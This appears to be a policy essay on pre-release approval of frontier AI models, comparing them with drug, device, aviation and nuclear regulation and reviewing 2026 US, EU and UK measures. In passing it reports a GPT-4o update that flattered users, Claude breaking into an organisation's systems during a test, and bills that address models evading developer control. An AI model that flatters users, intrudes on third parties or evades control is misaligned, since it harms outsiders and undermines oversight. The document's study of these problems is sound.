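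Anthropic is also trying a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues for slowing AI development but against stopping it, and recommends that legislators require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates of what such waits would achieve if companies applied them to every new model.

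| Wait | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used a model of AI progress built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

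Critics who want a much longer slowdown find the 14-day wait inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins improving itself. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Lifland is more positive, partly because a company that practises waiting may find it easier to wait longer later. The 14-day rule has a clear advantage over the training delay as a threshold because it begins with a definite event and ends on a definite date. However, staff still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

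### What makes a threshold bind

A threshold is most likely to be acted on when action is the default and any delay must be justified. Under the 1991 banking law, for example, an official who keeps a critically undercapitalised bank open must justify the decision in writing. At Davis-Besse, and with the 737 MAX after its first crash, normal operation continued while people who wanted to stop it had to make the case for doing so. The required action must also match the level of risk measured. If the FAA had been required to ground any fleet whose risk was far above the agency's guideline, or publish its reasons for not doing so, the December 2018 estimate would have been difficult to keep within a Seattle office.

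Who interprets the measurement and who can change the limit matter just as much. CAST's board had no financial interest in continuing the trial, and no single bank can amend the capital rules. AI developers set their own thresholds, interpret the results and bear the cost of stopping. An outside body with the power to enforce the limits could remove much of this conflict of interest. It could also bind competing developers at the same time, which Anthropic says a single company cannot do. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is still weak.

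A strict rule can fail if it measures the wrong thing, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank, so regulators need some discretion. The rules could let them act before a reading reaches the limit, but require an independent body's agreement for any delay after that. This would have let the NRC close Davis-Besse on a strong suspicion, and made it harder for FirstEnergy to negotiate a later date. Early action may need deadlines too, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were free to intervene and did not do so in time.

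For AI, the test result that triggers action could be a failure to rule out a dangerous ability, as it was for OpenAI in August. Testers can reach that result sooner than they can prove the ability exists. This trigger would also produce more false alarms, each holding back a model that might have been safe.

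## What delay costs

An official who holds products back until testers can rule out a danger will sometimes delay a good one. People can die for lack of it, but these deaths are harder to count than deaths from a dangerous product. The best attempts to count them come from medicine.

### Why false rejections are hard to see

Doctors could see the injuries thalidomide caused in babies and trace them to the drug. But when a patient dies while a useful drug is under review, the doctor records the disease as the cause of death, and the family may never hear of the drug. In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, asks how many people died waiting for each life-saving drug before its approval was announced.

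Wrongly approving a drug also tends to produce evidence of the mistake. Millions of people took Vioxx, so researchers could eventually measure the harm. Officials who wrongly reject a drug may never find out, because hardly anyone takes it.

Officials also have a personal reason to err toward delay, since they are less likely to be blamed for harm that is hard to see. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries too much about harm it might cause by acting and too little about harm it might cause by failing to act, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

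Patients can draw attention to the harm delay causes if they know what they are waiting for. In 1988, more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. But most people who would benefit from an unapproved drug have never heard of it, so they can't demand it.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

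The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure these losses in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a study of the law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a formula to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

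Losing these drugs matters only if some of them would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug after trying it. He found that drugs introduced just before the law kept their share of the market outside hospitals over the next few years, and that their share doubled in hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs. He concluded that few of the drugs introduced before the law had been useless. He also estimated the law's yearly effects on drug buyers as of 1970.

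| Effect | Peltzman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because fewer new drugs appeared | $300 million to $400 million |
| Higher prices because older drugs faced fewer new rivals | About $50 million |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs | $100 million to $150 million on pessimistic assumptions, and less than half of that if doctors learn from experience |

The net loss was comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion a year that Americans spent on drugs. Peltzman warned that the figures were rough orders of magnitude.

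One criticism of Peltzman's method is that it attributes to the law the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. The thalidomide disaster, for example, may have made companies more cautious even without the law. Britain, which had no such law, offers a partial check. The number of new drugs in the United States, relative to Britain, fell by 54 percent between 1960–61 and 1966–71. Peltzman's formula implies a fall of 66 percent for the later period. He thought the British comparison understated the law's effect, because British firms would also abandon drugs that they could not profitably sell in America.

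Peltzman's assumption that doctors learn from experience is more doubtful. Doctors had prescribed many drugs for decades before the FDA's review of pre-1962 products found them ineffective. If doctors could not tell which drugs worked, steady sales are poor evidence that a drug was useful. The comparison is inexact because the review included combinations of older drugs, which his main estimates exclude.

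Peltzman's own data also suggest that the law improved the average drug. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference could be due to chance.

The study also leaves out drug safety, and Peltzman accepted that its method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He reported that a separate analysis of such drugs made the law look worse. The fall in the number of new drugs is well documented, but how much it harmed patients is therefore much less certain.

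### The late approval of beta blockers

Other critics compare the dates when drugs became available in different countries. *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (Wardell, 1974) examined whether Britain had gained or lost by getting new drugs earlier than the United States. The best-known example of this "drug lag" is beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure.

The FDA approved the first beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* dates the drug's approval for its most important uses, high blood pressure and angina, to 1978. In 1981 the FDA approved another beta blocker, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks. A column in The Patriot Post (2011) reports that the agency expected timolol to save up to 17,000 lives a year, and concludes that as many as 100,000 people might have died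 waiting, a figure equal to roughly 17,000 deaths a year for six years.

The calculation assumes that American doctors would have given beta blockers to nearly all suitable heart attack patients from the mid-1970s, when the evidence was still developing. Smaller trials had suggested a benefit by 1974, but the large Norwegian trial of timolol appeared only in April 1981, and the FDA approved this use later that year. Propranolol was already on sale, so doctors who found the early evidence convincing could prescribe it to these patients without waiting for the FDA.

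The FDA also had some reason for caution. According to the same column, the agency had stopped approving beta blockers because some caused cancer in animals. Wardell later estimated that another beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By then its British maker had withdrawn it from general use because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining. Encainide and flecainide, which doctors gave to similar patients in the 1980s, turned out to increase deaths.

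Congress's auditors attributed the drug lag to both the FDA and the drug industry, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Earlier approval of beta blockers would probably have saved many lives, but 100,000 is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate.

Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA has never reviewed. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that this relatively unregulated market works well. If so, the requirement to prove effectiveness for each use may be too strict. But these drugs have already passed safety tests for another use, so this market provides little evidence about selling drugs without any approval.

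### Weighing the two errors

Drug regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) proposes setting this error rate separately for each disease.

A 2015 version by Montazerhodjat and Lo, under the same title, gives the method in detail. Let α be the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting one that works. Let *c*₁ be the harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects, and *c*₂ the harm from going without a working drug. If half of the drugs tested work, the expected harm per patient after the trial is

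½ × *c*₁ × α + ½ × *c*₂ × β

The method then adds the harm done during the trial. Some participants take a useless drug, and a larger trial makes everyone wait longer for a good drug. A computer finds the trial size and passing score that minimise the total.

Montazerhodjat and Lo took their estimates of harm from a national study of death and disability, on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). They set *c*₁ to 0.07 for every drug and *c*₂ to the severity of each disease.

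| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (*c*₂) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Resulting chance of rejecting a working drug | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, so the usual 2.5 percent is much too strict for the first and slightly too loose for the second.

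The gain for pancreatic cancer is large if the assumptions hold. In a trial of the same size, the usual threshold would reject about 19 percent of effective drugs instead of 1.2 percent. By the formula above, the expected harm after the trial would be about five times as great.

However, the result depends heavily on how many drugs work. With a 27.9 percent error rate, about 22 percent of the approved drugs would be useless if half of those tested worked. If only a tenth worked, about 72 percent would be useless, and the best threshold would be stricter. The method also doesn't account for companies' incentive to test a drug they know is useless in the hope that it passes by chance. At this error rate, a $100 million trial of such a drug could be profitable on average if approval would bring in at least $360 million.

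The FDA already accepts more risk for patients with few other options, as UCLA Anderson Review points out. Some doctors think it accepts too much. Sensible Medicine's *Is the FDA too lax* criticises the approval of olaparib for pancreatic cancer, because the drug delayed tumour growth without improving survival or quality of life. Tolerating a higher error rate helps patients only if the trial measures something that matters to them.

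### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

New medical devices have often reached patients earlier in Europe than in the United States. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found a gap of three to seven years for the heart and blood vessel devices they studied.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, examined whether earlier access had drawbacks. They followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that the EU approved between 2005 and 2010.

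| First approval | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

Hwang and colleagues found that safety alerts and recalls occurred at 2.9 times the rate among devices approved first in the EU (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2), after adjusting for differences such as device type and company size.

These figures do not prove that American review made devices safer. The first group includes 103 devices that had no American approval at all, and some may have lacked it because they were worse. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for everything. For example, companies may have launched their riskiest designs in Europe first. Devices approved first in the United States may also have reached Europe after American doctors discovered some of their faults.

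A later study in *JAMA* found no major consistent link between the evidence for a device before approval and serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Stricter testing is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference.

Alerts and recalls also don't count the patients a device helped while only Europeans could get it. But early approval may have helped Europeans less than it appears. Hwang told TCTMD, a news site for heart specialists, that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending new implants. Hwang and colleagues found published results from the main trials for only 37 of the 75 most innovative devices. All these devices predate the stricter EU rules that took effect in 2021.

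### When to test, release and withdraw

Henry and colleagues model the choice between testing for longer and learning from use. As before, *q* is the probability that a product is good. The model has four steps:

1. The firm pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers *q*. If *q* falls to a lower cutoff, *s*\*, the firm gives up.
2. If *q* rises to an upper cutoff, *S*\*, the product goes on sale.
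3. People keep learning about the product as they use it, and *q* continues to change.
4. If *q* falls to a third cutoff, *z*\*, the product comes off the market for good.

A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would set the cutoff for withdrawing a product between the cutoffs for abandoning and releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner abandons a product when the chance that it is good falls to 40 percent, releases it at 90 percent and withdraws it at 60 percent. At 75 percent, the planner would keep testing an unreleased product but leave a released one on sale. Testing before release can reveal a bad product without exposing the public to it. Withdrawing a released product would end both its benefits and the learning from its use, so the planner should require stronger evidence against a product to withdraw it than to delay its release.

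In practice the firm pays for the tests, and a regulator cannot make it continue testing. Suppose a vaccine would bring society $10 billion but its maker only $500 million. The remaining tests cost $100 million and have a 15 percent chance of leading to approval. The expected benefit to society is $1.5 billion, but the maker would expect to earn only $75 million and would stop. If a more lenient standard raised the chance of approval to 25 percent, the maker would expect $125 million and continue.

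In the model, the regulator should therefore be lenient, and the maker should be protected from lawsuits, when a good product brings large benefits to people other than its maker. A lenient regulator still requires evidence, but its cutoffs for approval and withdrawal are lower than the planner's. Lowering them slightly does little damage, because a product close to the ideal cutoff is nearly as good a bet as one that reaches it. If a product brings others little benefit, the regulator should use the planner's cutoffs and let lawsuits discourage firms from testing too much.

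Henry and colleagues acknowledge that subsidies for testing would weaken the case for leniency. They also cite aircraft certification as a lenient system that fits their predictions, noting that the Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification. Two crashes followed, so that fit does not show that the leniency was wise.

In the model, withdrawing a bad product ends the losses from it. This assumption fails if harm cannot be undone or continues after withdrawal, as when criminals keep copies of a dangerous AI model. The cost formula for late discovery has the same weakness because it counts harm only until withdrawal.

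Lasting harm can greatly raise the standard a product should meet before release. Suppose a good product brings a gain of 10 and a bad one does 10 of harm before the regulator withdraws it. If we ignore the cost of tests, release is worthwhile when the product is more than 50 percent likely to be good. If a bad product also does 90 of harm that withdrawal cannot prevent, that threshold rises to 91 percent. Leniency may still encourage firms to keep testing, but the regulator should start from a much stricter standard.

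### The costs of reviewing AI models

Reviews of AI models have so far been short compared with the regulatory process for a drug candidate, which Amodei estimates typically takes seven to eight years. A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary arrangement that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal publication Lawfare (2026). METR had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks, and Brundage and colleagues expect their most basic audit to take from a few weeks to a few months. Developers can do other work during a review, so it may delay release by less time than the review takes.

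Evidence about the other costs is much weaker. The table separates what people have measured from what they have only argued.

| Possible cost | Evidence for AI models | Nearest measurement in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits arrive later | Argued | Companies introduced fewer drugs after 1962, though the cost to patients is disputed |
| Defenders lack the best tools | Argued | None of the studies above |
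| Large firms gain an advantage | Estimates of audit costs; the effect on competition is argued | Peltzman's $50 million a year from weaker price competition |
| Foreign rivals catch up | Argued | Of 206 devices approved in both places, 63 percent were approved first in the EU |

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that delaying a model could slow progress across the whole economy. But customers can usually keep using the previous model during a review, so they lose only the improvement. If a new model were worth $10 billion a month and its predecessor $9 billion, a month's delay would cost $1 billion.

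For medicine, the delay may matter less than the time that drugs spend in trials. A month is about 1 percent of the seven to eight years that Amodei gives for trials. He wants faster approval of drugs that AI helps discover, because he expects the number of new candidates to overload the FDA.

Even a short delay can lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would save 1,200 more lives a year than its predecessor. During a 30-day review, about 100 people would die whom the new model would have saved. A review that could prevent a failure killing 20,000 people would save more lives than were lost to the delay only if the chance of that failure was above 0.5 percent. Nobody can yet estimate well how many lives a delay would take or how likely such a failure is. The 2026 pauses might provide some evidence about the first, if developers published what their customers lost by waiting.

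A strict time limit would reduce these losses but might make reviews worse, since drugs approved just before FDA deadlines had more safety problems later.

How much delay harms defenders depends on who can use a model while it is under review. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal attack them. If the review kept the model from everyone, criminals could go on using older tools while defenders waited for better ones. The essay accepts that defenders could reasonably get early access, which could give them a head start, although a small hospital might not be included.

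Large firms can afford a review more easily than small ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost at least $300,000, which is 6 percent of annual revenue for a start-up earning $5 million but trivial for a company earning billions. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic proposes, would remove most of this burden. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law weakened price competition among drug makers, which suggests that the concern about competition is reasonable, but his data explained very little of the variation in prices.

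Foreign rivals could gain customers while an American model was under review, though they would gain less of a technical advantage if the developer could continue its research in the meantime. Developers might also release their models abroad first, as many medical device makers did. An American surgeon could not easily implant a device sold only in Europe, but an attacker anywhere could use a model released there against American computers. A review in one country would then delay the benefits for its own residents without protecting them from much of the harm.

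## How far AI models fit these arrangements

Delaying a model's release for a month of review is worthwhile only if the regulator knows what to examine and can see it. Carpenter and Ezell describe six conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can identify the product and the firm behind it, knows how to measure the risk, can observe both testing and development, and has a manageable number of firms to watch. In 2024 they thought frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions, but that better tests or changes in the industry could bring it closer to meeting them.

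### Identifying the product

Everyone who takes a drug takes the same registered molecule, so the FDA can judge its risk from the combined experience of thousands of patients.

An AI model is much harder to define as a single product because it keeps changing after release. Customers can add tools to it or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning can also change the risk. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

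If a developer updated a model every two weeks and each review took 30 days, a year's updates would require more than two years of reviews. But OpenAI could still have released, without review, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users if only new models needed approval. The FAA has the same difficulty deciding what to review in new versions of old aircraft, and it did not understand how much had changed on the 737 MAX.

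Another difference is that an AI model can endanger outsiders while only its developer is using it. The model can attack them during a test, or a thief can copy it, whereas a drug candidate that never reaches the market usually hurts nobody. A regulator that acts only at release would miss these dangers, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for some earlier steps, such as a large training run. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports wrote to the US Senate to ask for more examination of models before companies use them internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

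Approval before release is least suited to models whose weights are published. Developers cannot take published weights back (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so a regulator would have to get the decision right the first time. American law may also make approval hard to require. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled, but Vagle (2026) proposes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include protections for speech however courts rule.

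### Identifying the firms

The FDA deals with a "sponsor" for each new drug. The sponsor is the company that submits the application, even if another company discovered the molecule. The leading AI developers are also easy to identify. Six companies signed the September accord with President Trump: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The businesses that build products on AI models also affect the risk. For example, a hospital might let a model change patients' prescriptions when the developer tested only how well it answers medical questions. Such businesses usually lack the expertise and access to test the model properly themselves. After the FDA approves a drug, licensed doctors control much of its use and can lose their licences for misusing it, but no comparable profession controls the use of AI.

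Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when a few large firms dominate an industry. The rising cost of training the best models pushes AI toward that structure, but more efficient methods let smaller developers build models that only the leaders could build a year or two earlier. Some of these developers are outside the United States and publish their models' weights. An American regulator could therefore watch the leading developers fairly easily, but not everyone who later catches up with them. For abilities that others will soon reproduce, approval would mainly give defenders time to repair their systems.

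### Measuring the risk

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for and can estimate their probability. With AI, regulators may be able to list a harm but not say how likely it is, which is called Knightian uncertainty. They may also be unable to list every harm. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, try only the attacks they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

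Testers can now measure some dangers reasonably well, such as the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra. They have no equally direct test of whether a developer might lose control of a model. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a blueprint for federal AI rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist.

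*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accepts that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough. It argues that the government should therefore license private testers now, because a market for their work would attract money and talent to the science needed to answer that question. This may well happen, but a licence normally shows that its holder can apply an accepted method, and these testers would have to invent one.

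Drug regulation also began before testing methods were mature. Congress required safety tests in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin trial, often regarded as the first modern randomised trial. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside the science. Poor tests are therefore a reason to revise the requirements often, but not a decisive reason to have none. However, the FDA of 1938 could at least rely on animal tests that would have revealed the elixir's toxicity.

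### Observing tests and development

A drug company would struggle to hide a trial in the United States, because it must notify the FDA and needs hospitals, doctors and an ethics committee. An AI developer can test a model privately on its own computers and repeat the test until the model passes. A model that fails a safety test half the time has a 97 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so a regulator who sees only the pass would learn almost nothing from it.

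Even drug regulators have incomplete information. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. Regulators watch banks much more closely. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, vastly more people than work at the federal AI testing centre.

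Training a frontier model is easier to notice than testing one, because it takes a large datacentre and a lot of electricity. Companies that rent out computing power could report large training runs to a regulator. Such reports would help less with a developer such as Google, which owns its datacentres, or with fine-tuning, which needs much less computing power.

A computing threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.25 × 10^25. California's threshold of 10^26 would not cover the new model, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 barely would. Legislators could lower the threshold over time, but it would then cover more and more developers, including many whose models were far behind the frontier.

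### The American experiment of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a form of review before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. National security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's abilities cross a classified threshold.
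3. If they do, a developer that has agreed to take part gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order covers only cyber abilities, the area where testing is most advanced, and it gives defenders a head start. But the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The government has also not published any criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers' money.

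Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was a good start. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it provided the basis for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and court scrutiny.

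The government was soon able to act without a mandatory system. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

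The White House finished the framework for its voluntary tests in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. In October Conner could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

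Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass published hacking tests and criminals might learn from the tests. But this does not justify hiding which companies the rules cover or how a company can challenge a decision.

These events show that the American government can stop a frontier model quickly without a new law, but they are a poor test of FDA-style approval. Approval also makes companies produce better evidence, which they can do only if they know what the regulator will accept. Outsiders cannot learn from a decision if they see neither the standard nor the results. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a product is safe to sell at home.

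The September accord is more open but weaker. The administration's AI task force and the companies set its first deadlines on December 3 (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

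### What the EU and Britain can require

The EU has clearer legal powers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

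The EU's arrangement for frontier models is closer to American car law than to drug law, because developers do not need the Commission's approval before release. It is still much stronger than the California and New York laws, which include no power of recall. But the Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market, so it offers less protection against a model that an American company uses only internally.

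Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created in 2023, has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. It has no power to demand access or block a release, so it has to rely on developers' cooperation. This has worked well so far with developers that want the help. For example, the institute found weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards and the company corrected them, but cooperation would not work with a developer that had something to hide.

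### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

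| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who may block a model | The federal government | The federal government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
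| Ground for blocking | The model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | An advanced model may not be released without approval | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet safety standards set by the government |

Like the European system for medical devices, the FRONTIER Act relies on private examiners, but it gives them no binding federal safety standard to apply. An earlier version, introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act combines private testing with the kind of approval before release that drugs require.

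The SAFE AI Act is more like nuclear regulation, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American power plants. The Act's evaluators would not depend on developers' fees, and they would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would address one of the main differences between AI and drugs. But the government would have to hire many more experts.

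The SAFE AI Act would also regulate more than the other bills. The government could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a stated level of human oversight, which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. For example, an organisation whose systems Claude broke into during a test might have a much clearer claim than it has now.

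The bill is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is timing. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Developers would probably release several new models in the meantime. Emergency orders to stop a model would be available almost immediately, but the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reserves them for a "serious and immediate danger", which officials might find hard to prove before the evaluators are in place.

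### Aircraft or nuclear material

Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for AI at present. All are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people when badly designed or operated. He thinks the most powerful AI systems may later, perhaps soon, be more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon. They would then threaten humanity as a whole, and governments might need much stronger measures. But he does not want legislators to design those measures yet, because they might misjudge dangers that have not appeared.

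Comparing AI models to aircraft leads to different rules than comparing them to nuclear material. The FAA asks whether a design is safe enough for airlines to use widely. Nuclear regulators restrict who may possess dangerous material, guard it, and account for it in very small quantities. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A model's weights are harder to control because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Advanced computer chips are a closer equivalent to nuclear material, since they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

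Frontier AI shares some features with both the aviation and nuclear industries. Millions of people use the models for ordinary work, which is a good reason to regulate them like aircraft. But stolen weights would be dangerous even if the developer had never released the model, and Amodei himself wants strict security for weights. Governments can therefore borrow particular rules from the nuclear industry without accepting the whole comparison.

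His advice to wait is more doubtful. Waiting for clearer evidence produces better rules, but the SAFE AI Act shows how long rules can take to come into force. Amodei thinks recent government action on AI is already at least a year behind the technology. If the next stage arrives quickly, legislators who haven't prepared for it will again act too late.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics of approval often suspect that large companies support it because it would burden their smaller rivals, but exempting small developers would largely answer this concern.

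A leaked bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress drew almost the opposite complaint, that the company wanted rules too weak to restrain it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

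*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes further limits of the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

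This was narrower than the main option in Anthropic's June framework, which let the agency itself block further releases after finding a violation. Hashim concludes that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want more protection from arbitrary decisions, because the government had taken two of its models off the market days after that framework appeared. A court hearing could provide that protection, but letting evaluators certify themselves would not, and it would make lenient evaluators easier to find.

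After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part of the draft that overrode state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.
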